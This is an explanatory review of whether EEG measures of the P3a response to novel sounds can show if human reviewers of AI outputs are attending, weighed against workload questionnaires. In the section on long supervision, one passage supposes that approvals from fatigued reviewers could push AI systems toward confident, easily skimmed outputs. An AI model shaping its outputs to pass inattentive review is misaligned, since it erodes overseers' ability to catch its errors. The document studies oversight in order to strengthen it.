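# The P3a brain response as a test of whether human reviewers attend to AI outputs, compared with self-reported workload

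## Why it is hard to tell whether a reviewer is attending

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people supervise what an AI system does and can step in when it goes wrong. In one common form, a reviewer checks the system's outputs and accepts, corrects or rejects each one. This protects people only if the reviewer attends to the outputs, and office records don't directly show whether the reviewer did. One proposed test is to play unexpected sounds while reviewers work and measure the P3a, a brief brain response to such sounds, using electrodes on the scalp. An easier alternative is to ask the reviewers, for instance with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire about how demanding a task was.

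Suppose a reviewer checks code written for a membership club by an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Forty changes in a row have been fine. The forty-first calculates what a member owes but ignores refunds instead of subtracting them. It still passes the automatic checks. The reviewer reruns the example that came with the task, sees a plausible total and approves the change after six minutes. The log records an approval and a time stamp. If a manager asks about it later, the reviewer will probably say, sincerely, that the code seemed correct.

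The refund error comes from an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks did not catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 attempts with a recorded outcome and missed it in 43. After 34 of those 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 attempts, they took at least one checking step beyond the compulsory one, but often the step was too general to expose anything, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five attempts, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not see what it meant.

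The time a reviewer spends on a task is an ambiguous sign of attention, since an expert can be quick and a distracted person can leave a window open. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average where they recognised the defect and 5.8 where they missed it, but some of the extra minutes presumably went on repairing the code. Eye movements and the heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch did no better as markers of a successful review. Participants rated themselves as more thorough on the tasks where they caught the defect (4.14 against 3.49 out of 5), but these ratings were useful mainly for comparing a person with themselves. A high rating from one participant did not mean more checking than a lower rating from another.

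A good review requires attention, but an attentive reviewer can still miss errors, so a missed error does not prove inattention. In the same experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, but some of the beginners may have attended closely to code they could not judge.

Approval rates are also ambiguous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so even a perfectly attentive person would approve nearly all of them. To distinguish attentive from inattentive approval, the company had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers and swap one request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after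 fifty or more requests.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check, and the testers had nothing of their own at stake. People protecting their own files might do better. Judging a permission request is also a much smaller task than judging a finished piece of work. The fall over the session is harder to explain by low stakes, since the stakes were low from the start, but the testers who got through fifty requests may have clicked faster from the beginning.

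Written comments also don't reliably show whether a reviewer is attending. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of people reviewing AI-written code, found signs of habituation (a weakening response to something repeated) in how they approved changes, but no matching decline in the language of their reviews.

### What long supervision does to attention

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in chemical plants and flight decks, where designers had automated whatever they could and left people to watch over the rest. She argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, and that operators stop monitoring equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Plants tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge objected that "people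 can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Clicking to approve an AI output demands even less than writing a log entry.

Her half-hour limit goes back to experiments that Norman Mackworth began publishing in 1948. People watched a clock-like device for occasional double steps of its pointer and missed more of them as the watch went on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that a telephone call, a break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay special attention had no effect. The decline is among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) still lists its cause among the open questions.

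Part of the dispute bears directly on auditing. Many researchers analyse these experiments with signal detection theory, which splits performance into two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person can tell faults from non-faults. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. With H for the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer flags and F for the share of sound outputs flagged by mistake,

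d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones. Then d′ is about 2.1 and c about 0.2. Now let the same reviewer attend to a random half of the outputs and wave the others through. The rates drop to 40% and 5%, d′ falls to about 1.4 and c rises to about 0.9. On paper the reviewer has become worse at seeing faults and also more reluctant to report them. Neither happened. The reviewer stopped looking half of the time. Klein and Feltmate make the general point that lapses of this kind are difficult to distinguish from a real change in sensitivity and criterion, so even a complete record of hits and misses leaves the state of attention open.

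The half-hour figure should not be applied to AI review. Mackworth's subjects watched a display on which almost nothing happened, whereas a reviewer gets new material each time and has to respond to all of it. This may slow the decline or only change its form. Anthropic's figures, which fell from 17% to 5%, are more relevant evidence, with the reservations above.

People can over-rely on automation without being tired. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe a flight-simulation experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues. Participants who monitored a system by hand detected more than 70% of its failures. When automation took over the monitoring and they had two other tasks to do, they noticed far fewer of the failures it missed. Detection did not drop when supervising the automation was their only task.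 This suggests that people move their attention to wherever it seems more useful, and a reviewer with other work waiting is in much the same position as the participants with three tasks. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that this shift is rational when the system is reliable. If nothing bad happens for a while, it can become what Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness".

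A single correct output may be enough to bring this about. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct output came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only suggestive.

People who only supervise a system also stop perceiving what it is doing, or perceive it without understanding what it means or what will happen next. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system cannot prepare this way. In the 1972 crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011, the crew concentrated on a warning light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged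 and the plane was slowly descending.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly interrupts the user for approval. Users develop "approval fatigue" and keep approving but stop looking closely at what they approve. Over time, they also get less practice at the work itself and lose the skill to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also worry that if developers treat approvals as evidence of good work during training, a tired reviewer's approvals can push the system towards confident, easily skimmed outputs, which are even harder to review well.

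Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and its two halves do not have equal support. The claim about lost skill relies on evidence from older kinds of automation, early studies of AI use and users' self-reports. The claim about approval fatigue has industry backing, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both identify it as a core vulnerability. The warning signs that Mitchell and colleagues propose include review times that shrink while approval rates stay constant, and a falling rate of disagreement with the agent. Either could equally occur because the reviewer has learned the job or because the agent has improved.

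### Attention, workload, alertness and mind wandering

People may mean any of several things when they say a reviewer has "switched off", and a test that measures one can miss the others.

*Attention to the outputs* means selecting the material under review, rather than anything else, to perceive and think about. Sustained attention means doing this for a long time.

*Workload* is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task takes up. Researchers do not agree on a single definition, but *Dual Frequency Head Maps* identifies a common core, which is the relation between what the task demands and what the person can supply. Reviewing the same output can therefore be a heavy load for a novice and a light one for an expert.

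*Alertness* is a general readiness to react, not directed at anything in particular, and it drops after a bad night's sleep. Some vigilance researchers test it by timing how fast people stop a counter that appears without warning, and use a different task to test how well people spot rare critical events.

*Mind wandering* is thought unrelated to the current task. Gouraud and colleagues collected estimates of how often it happens, which range from 24% to 60% of the time. People can do it deliberately or without meaning to, and they do not always notice, which limits what they can report on any questionnaire afterwards. In one simulator study that Gouraud and colleagues describe, pilots had more unrelated thoughts under higher levels of automation when they had nothing to do with the system, even though they could have used the time to plan the rest of the flight.

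A reviewer can be wide awake but thinking about a holiday instead of the outputs. Low workload is especially uninformative about attention. An expert reviewing short, easy outputs may read every one properly with plenty of capacity to spare, then take in nothing the next day with similar outputs and the same low workload. Too little work can even encourage mind wandering by lowering motivation, as *Applications of EEG indices for the quantification of human cognitive performance* notes. Trust in the system is also distinct from attention. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, a study of people supervising automation, found that mind wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was.

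Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to separate disengagement from reduced vigilance in a task that resembles AI review. Twelve people spent about 90 minutes accepting or rejecting an autopilot's decisions. The researchers varied the wait between decisions from 8 to 92 seconds to make people disengage, and relied on the passing of time to lower their vigilance. People responded more slowly when waits were longer. They explored the display less both with longer waits and as time passed, but other measures, including blinks and eyelid opening, distinguished the two effects. The sample is small, and a long wait is only an indirect way to produce disengagement, but the result is still a reason not to treat disengagement and reduced vigilance as one quantity.

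### What electrodes on the scalp record

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes in a cap or headset to record the small voltages that brain activity produces on the scalp. It follows changes within thousandths of a second. It is appealing here because it doesn't require the reviewer to answer questions, so it can register a change even when the reviewer doesn't notice a lapse in attention.

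The raw EEG trace fluctuates continuously, and the response to any one event is usually invisible in it. Researchers therefore present the event many times, cut out the stretch of EEG after each presentation, line up the stretches and average them. Activity unrelated to the event tends to cancel, leaving the event-related potential (ERP), the average response to that event. Its peaks and troughs are tiny. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, list maximum sizes of 5 to 15 microvolts (millionths of a volt) for a family of ERPs that follow people's responses and the feedback on them.

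The background is often bigger than the signal, and a blink or a clenched jaw can be many times bigger. If the background varies randomly by σ microvolts from one presentation to the next, averaging N presentations reduces that variation to σ/√N. With σ at 20 microvolts, the uncertainty is larger than the response itself after one presentation, 2 microvolts after a hundred, and 1 microvolt after four hundred. An ERP therefore normally reflects attention over a stretch of work, and can seldom show whether the reviewer was attending at the moment of one particular approval.

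### Three states of a reviewer

A useful test has to distinguish at least three states. An absorbed reviewer is using nearly all of their capacity on the outputs. Under workload this high, people can fail to hear even auditory alerts. A reviewer who is attending with capacity to spare reads the outputs properly and still notices a colleague at the door. A drifting reviewer is thinking about something else while the outputs are on the screen, but may go on clicking at the usual pace.

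| State | Attention to the outputs | Workload from the review | Reaction to an unrelated sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed in the review | High | High | Probably weak |
| Attending with capacity to spare | High | Low to moderate | Probably strong |
| Drifting | Low | Usually low | Uncertain, possibly weak |

A weak brain response to a sound could come from a diligent reviewer or an inattentive one. A diligent reviewer may have little capacity left to process the sound. A reviewer whose mind is wandering has capacity free, but is partly cut off from their surroundings and, according to Gouraud and colleagues, shows little or no reaction to outside stimuli. Workload ratings have a different problem, because an easy review and a neglected one can both feel undemanding.

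Reviewers will not always fit the table. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* (Dehais, Lafont and colleagues, 2020) lists effort withdrawal as a separate state from mind wandering. A reviewer who gives up because the outputs are too hard may report a high workload while attending to very little. Alertness can also vary within each row. An auditor mostly needs to distinguish the drifting reviewer from the two who are attending, and would do real harm by confusing drifting with absorption.

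## How an unexpected sound produces the P3a and how it is measured

Researchers use the oddball task to measure how strongly a person's brain reacts to unrelated sounds. The person hears a stream of identical sounds with rare, different ones mixed in at random. In the active form, the person presses a button for each rare sound or counts them. In the passive form, researchers tell the person to ignore the sounds and usually give them something else to do.

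Either form can include a third kind of sound. In an active three-stimulus task, a person might press a button for each rare high tone among low tones and do nothing when a dog barks. Psychologists call the bark a distracter. In a passive three-stimulus task, no sound needs a response, and the bark is just the most surprising one. Only a passive task suits reviewers at work, because an active one would give them a second task. However, passive tasks generally produce smaller responses than active ones, as Polich (2007) notes in the review *Updating P300*.

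### How researchers separated the P3a from the P3b

*Evoked-potential correlates of stimulus uncertainty* (1965) described a positive wave that peaked about 300 ms after a sound or a flash. Its size depended on how uncertain people were about which of the two was coming. Researchers named it the P300, or P3, and at first treated it as a single response.

Two papers from 1975 showed that the P300 was at least two responses. One, by Squires, Squires and Hillyard, used sounds. *Event-related potentials in clinical research* (Duncan, Barry and colleagues, 2009) credits them with the distinction still in use. A rare event that matters to the task evokes the P3b, which typically peaks at 300 ms or later and is largest towards the back of the head. A rare event that doesn't matter to the task can evoke the P3a, which peaks earlier, at about 250 to 300 ms, and is largest over the front and middle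 of the head.

The other paper, *Stimulus Novelty, Task Relevance and the Visual Evoked Potential in Man*, used pictures. Courchesne, Hillyard and Galambos had people count how often the numeral 4 appeared, and also showed them images that were irrelevant to the count. The counted 4s and simple irrelevant images both evoked a P3 towards the back of the head. Only novel images evoked a large P3 at the front. Courchesne and colleagues concluded that the P3 was a family of waves with different sources in the brain and different psychological meanings.

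Researchers were unsure for years whether the wave evoked by strange pictures and noises was the same as the P3a evoked by a rare plain tone, and some papers still call the response to strange pictures and noises the "novelty P3". Polich considers the two waves variants of one response, partly because Simons and colleagues repeated both original tasks in 2001 and found no difference between them. Only about 10 to 15% of healthy young adults show an easily visible P3a in response to plain tones, so many later experiments use barks, laughter and helicopter noise.

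The P3a also depends on how hard the task is. When target and standard tones were hard to tell apart, the distracter evoked a larger wave than the target over the front and middle of the head. When they were easy to tell apart, the distracter's wave was largest further back. In another experiment that Polich describes, 120 young adults pressed a button for a slightly larger circle among smaller ones, with occasional checkerboards as distracters. People whose P3b came later tended to respond later, but the timing of the P3a was only weakly related to response time.

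In an audit, the sounds therefore have to stay irrelevant. If reviewers thought they were supposed to notice the barks, perhaps because their employer was checking whether they did, the barks would become something like targets. They would then probably evoke a P3b as well, which overlaps in time with the P3a.

### What happens in the brain after a novel sound

Suppose a reviewer reading a refund calculation hears a dog bark through their headphones. A widely used account by Carles Escera and colleagues divides the next half second or so into three stages. *From Driver to Supervisor* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023) gives approximate times for them.

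The brain detects a change in sound at about 100 to 150 ms, and two negative waves mark this stage. The N1 is a response to the start of a sound and is larger when the sound differs from those before it. The mismatch negativity appears when a sound does not fit the memory trace left by earlier sounds. Duncan and colleagues put its size at 0.5 to 5 microvolts and locate its source mainly in the auditory cortex on both sides of the brain. It does not require attention, and doctors can record it even from some patients in a coma, so it is not evidence that a reviewer is reading or even awake. In coma patients, its presence helps to predict that they will wake.

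At about 250 to 400 ms, the brain evaluates the sound, and the P3a appears. At about 500 to 600 ms, once the bark has proved irrelevant, attention returns to the refund calculation, and another negative wave appears, called the reorienting negativity.

Some direct evidence suggests that the P3a is more closely related to distraction than the mismatch negativity is. *Bottom-Up Influences on Working Memory* describes an experiment with irrelevant pitch changes of different sizes. The smallest change, 1%, slowed people's responses on some trials but not on others. The mismatch negativity was similar in both sets of trials, but the P3a and the reorienting negativity appeared only on the trials with slower responses.

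However, a P3a can appear without a measurable mismatch negativity before it or a reorienting negativity after it.

Horváth (2014), in *Sensory ERP effects in auditory distraction*, also questioned whether the P3a is involved in starting the switch of attention. Sixteen volunteers heard tones lasting either 150 or 600 ms and pressed a button for one of the two lengths. One tone in eight had an unusual pitch, which was irrelevant to the task. People responded more slowly to these tones and pressed wrongly more often (4.3% against 2.8%).

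The volunteers were listening for the tones to end, so their brains produced an extra response when an ordinary short tone ended. This extra response was missing after a change of pitch. It would have peaked about 310 ms after the start of the tone, and the P3a peaked at 318 ms. Horváth reasoned that attention must have left the task before the P3a arose, so the P3a cannot drive the initial switch. On this view, a P3a still shows that the listener has registered the sound, but it reflects processing that happens after attention has begun to move.

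### Brain regions and transmitters

Electrical current spreads through tissue, so a wave that is largest at the front of the scalp may come from elsewhere in the brain. Studies of patients with brain damage give better evidence of where the P3a comes from. According to Polich, people with frontal-lobe lesions have a reduced P3a, but their P3b is still largest at the back of the head. Damage confined to the hippocampus, a deep brain structure important for memory, also reduces the P3a that novel distracters produce and leaves the P3b normal. Damage where the temporal and parietal lobes meet greatly reduces the P300 over the back of the head. The P3a therefore seems to depend on a network that includes the frontal lobes, but researchers have not mapped this network precisely.

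The chemistry is more controversial. Polich linked the P3a to the transmitter dopamine and the P3b to noradrenaline, based partly on a comparison of three groups of seven people. The P3a was strong in healthy people, weaker in people with restless legs syndrome and almost absent in people with Parkinson's disease, which matches the order of their presumed dopamine deficits. But the Parkinson's patients also had a much smaller P3b, so the results don't clearly link dopamine to the P3a alone, and the groups were very small.

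*Beta receptor-mediated modulation of the oddball P3 but not error-related ERP components* notes that the most consistent drug effects on the P3 have probably come from studies of the noradrenaline system. *Development, Insults and Predisposing Factors of the Brain's Predictive Coding System* describes the role of transmitters in the P300 as still under discussion. Whichever transmitter matters most, an illness or medicine that affects it could change a reviewer's P3a without changing how well the reviewer pays attention.

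### From scalp voltages to one number

The test-track experiment by Figalová and colleagues illustrates the whole procedure. Thirty people drove a car or supervised it while it drove itself, and sounds played through their headphones. *Manipulating Drivers' Mental Workload* (Figalová, Pollatos and colleagues, 2023) used the same schedule of sounds in a driving simulator. A study of reviewers could use this schedule almost unchanged.

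In each driving condition, people heard 450 frequent tones, 90 rare tones and 90 novel sounds over about 17 minutes. The tones were plain beeps at 700 and 300 Hz, and the researchers varied which was the frequent one. The novel sounds were 30 recordings, including laughter, a helicopter and animal noises, each played three times. Every sound lasted 336 ms, and a new one started about every 1.5 seconds. Novel sounds came about every 11 seconds on average, always after at least one frequent tone.

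Each person in the test-track study wore a cap with 32 electrodes. An EEG amplifier records differences in voltage, so each electrode needs a reference to compare it with. Duncan and colleagues name the earlobe and the bone behind the ear as the most common references, but the test-track team used the average of all the electrodes. The choice of reference changes the voltages, so P3a sizes may not be comparable between laboratories that use different references. Duncan and colleagues also recommend at least three electrodes along the midline, at the front (Fz), middle (Cz) and back (Pz), and others near the eyes.

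**Filtering.** Filters remove fluctuations that are too slow or too fast to belong to the response. The test-track team kept those between 0.1 and 30 cycles per second (Hz). The lower limit must be low because the P300 is itself a slow wave. Duncan and colleagues consider 0.01 Hz ideal and 0.1 Hz the highest acceptable value. The team also removed interference from power lines and replaced channels whose signals differed too much from those predicted using the other channels, on average about five of the 32.

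**Eye and muscle signals.** Blinks and muscle tension produce electrical signals that reach all the electrodes at different strengths. Independent component analysis estimates a set of separate sources that, mixed together, could have produced the recording. A blink, for example, usually appears as one source that is strongest near the forehead. Software then classifies each source, and the researchers rebuild the recording from those that most likely come from the brain. The separation is never perfect, so this can remove some brain activity along with the blinks and leave some muscle activity behind.

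**Epochs.** The researchers cut out a stretch of EEG (an epoch) from 200 ms before each sound to 800 ms after it. They subtracted each epoch's average voltage before the sound from the whole epoch, so that all epochs started from about zero. They discarded epochs with sudden jumps in voltage and analyzed about 84% of all epochs.

**Averaging.** Epoch number i contains the response s(t), which the sound evokes each time, and background activity nᵢ(t), which varies. The average of N epochs is

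x̄(t) = (1/N) Σ xᵢ(t) = s(t) + (1/N) Σ nᵢ(t).

The σ/√N rule for the remaining noise follows from this if the background is independent from one epoch to the next. The sum of N background terms then has variance Nσ², and dividing the sum by N leaves a variance of σ²/N. The formula also assumes that the brain responds in the same way every time, which is only approximately true because a bark is less surprising the third time someone hears it.

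**Difference wave.** The response to a bark includes activity that any sound would evoke. To remove this, the researchers subtracted the average for the frequent tones from the average for the novel sounds:

D(t) = x̄_novel(t) − x̄_frequent(t).

The noise from both averages goes into the result:

noise in D = σ √(1/N_novel + 1/N_frequent).

If σ is 20 microvolts and every epoch is usable, this gives 20 × √(1/90 + 1/450), or about 2.3 microvolts. Most of this noise comes from the novel sounds, so even an unlimited number of frequent tones would only reduce it to 2.1 microvolts. Halving it would take four times as many sounds of both kinds and more than an hour of listening. Cleaning the data and averaging over neighbouring electrodes can also lower the noise.

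**Mean voltage in a time window.** The P3a amplitude is usually the average height of the difference wave between two times, t₁ and t₂:

P3a = [1/(t₂ − t₁)] ∫ D(t) dt, taken from t₁ to t₂.

The test-track team first averaged the signals from Fz and two electrodes near it. To choose the time window, they combined the signals from all three driving conditions into one wave, found its peak at 354 ms and took 25 ms on either side. The paper gives the end of the window as 374 ms, but 354 plus 25 is 379. Combining the conditions first stops an analyst from picking the window in which the conditions differ most.

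Some researchers use the highest point of the wave instead of the mean. Cahn and Polich used the mean in *Meditation (Vipassana) and the P3a Event-Related Brain Potential* because many of their participants' waves had no single clear peak. Noise also tends to raise the highest point, so a person with a noisier recording can seem to have a larger P3a.

A difference wave can also change because the response to the *frequent* sounds changes. In Horváth's experiment, the P3a in the difference wave was larger for short tones than for long ones, even though the short and long unusual tones evoked about the same voltage at that moment. The end of an ordinary short tone evoked an extra negative response, and subtracting it made the P3a look bigger. This probably didn't distort the P3a in the driving studies, because their sounds lasted 336 ms and a response to the ending would peak at around 500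 ms, well after the P3a window. An auditor should still look at both averages as well as the difference between them.

### One value for 17 minutes

The procedure produces one P3a value per person for 17 minutes of work, but a lapse of attention may last only seconds. If the reviewer's thoughts drift for 20 seconds, about two of the 90 novel sounds occur in that time. Even if neither evoked a P3a, the average would drop by only about 2%.

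Longer lapses do affect the average, but it cannot show how they were distributed. If the P3a has size A while the reviewer is in one state and size B during a fraction p of the sounds, when the reviewer is in another, the measured value is

(1 − p)A + pB.

If A is 6 microvolts, B is zero and p is one half, the result is 3 microvolts. A reviewer whose response stayed at 3 microvolts throughout would get the same result.

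Analysing shorter stretches helps only a little. Duncan and colleagues recommend at least 36 usable epochs of each kind for a reliable P300, though they mention evidence that 20 may be enough. With a novel sound every 11 seconds, collecting 36 takes nearly seven minutes and collecting 20 takes nearly four, even if none are lost. A faster schedule would collect them sooner. Cahn and Polich played 250 sounds about a second apart, a tenth of them bursts of white noise, and got about 20 usable responses to the noise per person. But rare sounds that follow each other quickly generally evoke smaller P300s, and the weaker signal offsets some of the time saved.

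### What else changes the amplitude

The P3a can grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to how a reviewer is working.

Novelty has a large effect on the P3a. In one experiment, listeners heard six kinds of rare sound in a single stream of tones. Environmental sounds and bursts of white noise evoked a P3a, but tones that differed only in pitch, length or loudness did not. The P3a also depends on predictability. It disappeared when visual cues announced whether the next tone would have an unusual pitch, although the earlier detection responses remained. A reviewer who can guess when the next bark is coming may therefore have a small P3a for that reason alone.

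The P3a response to novel distracters weakens quickly with repetition, as Polich notes. In the test-track experiment, each of the 30 recordings played three times per condition, so people had heard each one nine times by the end of the third condition. The researchers varied the order of the conditions between people, which spreads this effect evenly across the group averages. Varying the order does not help with a single reviewer, whose afternoon value may be lower than the morning value just because the sounds have become familiar. An employer who tested the same people every week would need a large supply of new sounds.

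The evidence on *loudness* is less consistent. Corral, Yago and colleagues, in *Changes in frequency, duration or intensity of the auditory input*, concluded from an experiment with 12 people that a change in loudness can trigger an involuntary switch of attention. The experiment with six kinds of rare sound found no P3a for louder or softer tones. The size of the change and the surrounding sounds probably explain some of the disagreement. A sound's effect depends on how much it stands out, and a bark at 75 decibels stands out more in a quiet office than in a moving car. Reviewers need the same headphones, volume and background noise each time for their P3a values to be comparable.

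As people get older, the P300 comes later and shifts towards the front of the head. An older person can therefore have a larger P3a at the frontal electrodes than a younger colleague who is attending equally well.

A delayed P3a becomes a problem when the analyst uses the same *time window* for everyone. In their simulator study, Figalová and colleagues tested participants who were 24 years old on average. The P3a peaked at 328 ms, and they used a window from 303 to 353 ms. On the test track, where participants averaged 40, the peak came 26 ms later. Age may have contributed, but so may the real car and the different task.

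A badly placed window can make a P3a look much smaller than it is. For example, if a bell-shaped P3a with a height of 6 microvolts and a standard deviation of 40 ms peaks in the middle of the simulator study's window, the mean voltage in the window is 5.6 microvolts. If the same wave arrives 60 ms later, the mean is 2.1 microvolts, less than half as much, even though the brain's response is just as large. Setting the window separately for each person would avoid this, but it is difficult when a person's wave is noisy, and it would let an auditor choose a window that gives the result they want. The rule for choosing the window therefore has to be set before anyone looks at a reviewer's data.

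## What a smaller P3a says about a person's attention

The main argument for testing reviewers with the P3a is that mental capacity is limited. A demanding review takes up most of it and leaves little for a barking dog, so the P3a to the bark shrinks. Psychologists call the bark a probe sound when they use it this way. In its simplest form, the argument is

P3a = k(C − L),

where C is the reviewer's total capacity, L is the part the review takes up, and k converts spare capacity into microvolts. The value of k depends on the person and the sound. If a reviewer's P3a falls from 6 to 3 microvolts between two batches of outputs, and C and k have stayed the same, the second batch left half as much capacity free.

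If this is right, a small P3a should reassure an auditor, because a reviewer who hardly registers the bark must be busy with the outputs. That conclusion holds only if harder work shrinks the P3a and nothing else that happens to reviewers shrinks it as much.

### Does harder work shrink the response?

Kramer, Trejo and Humphrey (1995), in *Assessment of Mental Workload with Task-Irrelevant Auditory Probes*, tested ten highly trained Navy radar operators, who had to detect and identify targets on a simulated radar display while ignoring a series of tones. The researchers changed the difficulty by varying the density and type of targets. Before the radar task, the operators did a listening task, in which they responded to one of two rare tones and ignored the other.

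The N1 and the mismatch negativity, the two early waves that mark the detection of a sound, shrank when the radar task began and again when it got harder, as did the N200, another negative wave. The P300 shrank only when the task began. A change of instructions could explain some of that drop, because the operators listened for tones before the task and ignored them during it. An auditor would normally compare one stretch of reviewing with another. The closest equivalent here is the comparison between easy and hard radar work, and the P300 did not distinguish them.

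*Primary task demands modulate P3a amplitude* (Harmony and colleagues, 2000) had a better comparison condition. Ten people saw five letters, rearranged them into a word and said it aloud. In the control condition, they saw one letter repeated five times and said "A". Tones played in both conditions, most at 1,000 Hz and 15% at 1,050 Hz. The two conditions looked similar and both ended in a spoken answer, so the main difference was the mental work. The P3a was smaller when people were making words, while the N1 and the mismatch negativity were about the same in both conditions. The analysis used only trials with correct answers, so the P3a was smaller even though people were doing the task successfully.

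Harmony's task resembles reviewing AI text more than radar monitoring does, since it involves reading and holding language in mind. But it compares real work with almost none. An auditor would need the P3a to distinguish a hard review from a moderately easy one, and in Kramer's experiment the early waves, rather than the P3a, showed roughly this kind of difference.

Frey, Daniel and colleagues (2016), in *Framework for Electroencephalography-based Evaluation of User Experience*, tested more levels of difficulty. Twelve people guided a character through a maze by remembering a sequence of symbols. Most of the background sounds were low, but a fifth were high. Software trained on each player's EEG from a session spent counting the high sounds estimated how strongly the player noticed them during the game. Players chose the right direction 98%, 89%, 83% and 55% of the time at the four levels.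 The brain response was clearly weaker only at the hardest level, whereas NASA-TLX ratings from a separate group of 15 players differed between all four levels.

The software's estimate is not a P3a amplitude, and because the software was trained with sounds that people were counting, its estimate may partly reflect the P3b. Still, if probe responses drop clearly only when people are close to overload, they won't show most of the differences between ordinary reviews.

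More surprising sounds might help. In *Auditory probe sensitivity to mental workload changes* (2001), 15 volunteers monitored gauges, did mental arithmetic, or both, while hearing frequent tones, rare higher tones and novel sounds. The N1 and P3 were both sensitive to workload, and performance was worse when people did the two tasks at once. The paper's reason for preferring novel sounds is that people with spare capacity can still ignore a dull tone, but a novel sound captures attention involuntarily. *Visual task complexity modulates the brain's response to unattended auditory novelty* (2005) likewise reports that responses to odd tones and novel sounds changed when a joystick became harder to control.

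### Evidence against the capacity account

In *Evidence for the auditory P3a reflecting an automatic process*, Muller-Gass, Macdonald and colleagues (2007) concluded the opposite, that the P3a may be strongly automatic, neither requiring attention nor depending on it. People tracked moving objects on a screen while sounds played in very quick succession, a few of them 10 decibels louder or 20 decibels softer than the rest. The researchers made the tracking harder by adding objects. The P3a appeared even during the hardest tracking, and its size did not change with difficulty. Only a later negative wave, at 350 to 400 ms, changed.

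If that were true in general, L would drop out of the formula and a reviewer's P3a would contain no information about workload. The positive results make this unlikely, but it is not clear why the experiments disagree. Making the joystick task harder affected the response even though that task relied on vision, as object tracking does. The disagreement therefore does not seem to arise simply because tracking objects loads vision while rearranging letters loads language and memory. The rapid schedule and the use of loudness changes may have contributed.

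The choice of sounds also matters. Schroger (2000) found that small pitch changes evoked a P3a when people were judging how long the tones lasted, but not when they ignored the tones. A reviewer who was supposed to ignore such tones might therefore have no P3a even at low workload, so a higher workload could not reduce it.

High load can even make people more distractible. Kam and Handy (2013), in *The neurocognitive consequences of the wandering mind*, note that extreme demands on working memory, which holds and manipulates information for a few seconds, can weaken people's ability to shut out irrelevant events. A reviewer keeping six requirements in mind while reading code could therefore react more strongly to a bark.

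Kok (2001), in *On the utility of P3 amplitude as a measure of processing capacity*, gives a more general reason for caution. Researchers have mainly changed how much capacity people give to a task by making it harder or by telling them it is more important. If the P3 to the task's own stimuli measured the capacity invested in them, both methods should change it in the same direction, but they have opposite effects. Kok suggests that a harder task often changes which mental steps people go through, and that this interferes with the processes that produce the P3.

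Kok's warning is about stimuli that matter to the task, so it applies most directly to the P3b. But moving a reviewer from short summaries to long programs also changes how they read, what they remember and what kinds of decisions they make, as well as how much capacity they use. Even if workload halved the P3a, the drop would not show what share of the reviewer's capacity the programs took up.

### Mind wandering can shrink the response too

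Mind wandering is a bigger problem for auditing. Kam and Handy describe two theories of it that make different predictions about how people process irrelevant events. According to the executive failure hypothesis, people's minds wander because they fail to keep their attention on the task, so they process irrelevant events at least as much as before. According to the decoupling hypothesis, people turn inward to maintain their train of thought and process outside events less, whether or not those events matter to the task.

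The P3a would be easier for auditors to interpret if mind-wandering were a failure of executive control. A drifting reviewer would then have a normal or large P3a, and a small one would indicate hard work. Most of the evidence instead favours perceptual decoupling, in which a drifting reviewer responds less to outside events and so could also have a small P3a.

In *Absorbed in Thought*, Barron, Riby and colleagues (2011) tested the two theories with 25 people, who looked for a rare target among frequent images while rare novel images appeared as distractors. Immediately afterwards, the participants filled in a questionnaire about how much they had thought about other things. According to Kam and Handy, the researchers sorted them into three groups by their answers. People who reported a lot of mind wandering had weaker P3 responses to both the targets and the distractors. If their minds had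 wandered because they were easily distracted, their response to the distractors should have been at least as strong as other people's.

This experiment used images, not sounds, and it compared different people with each other. People who daydream a lot might have smaller P3a responses even when they are concentrating, so a better test is to compare the same person's responses when daydreaming and when concentrating.

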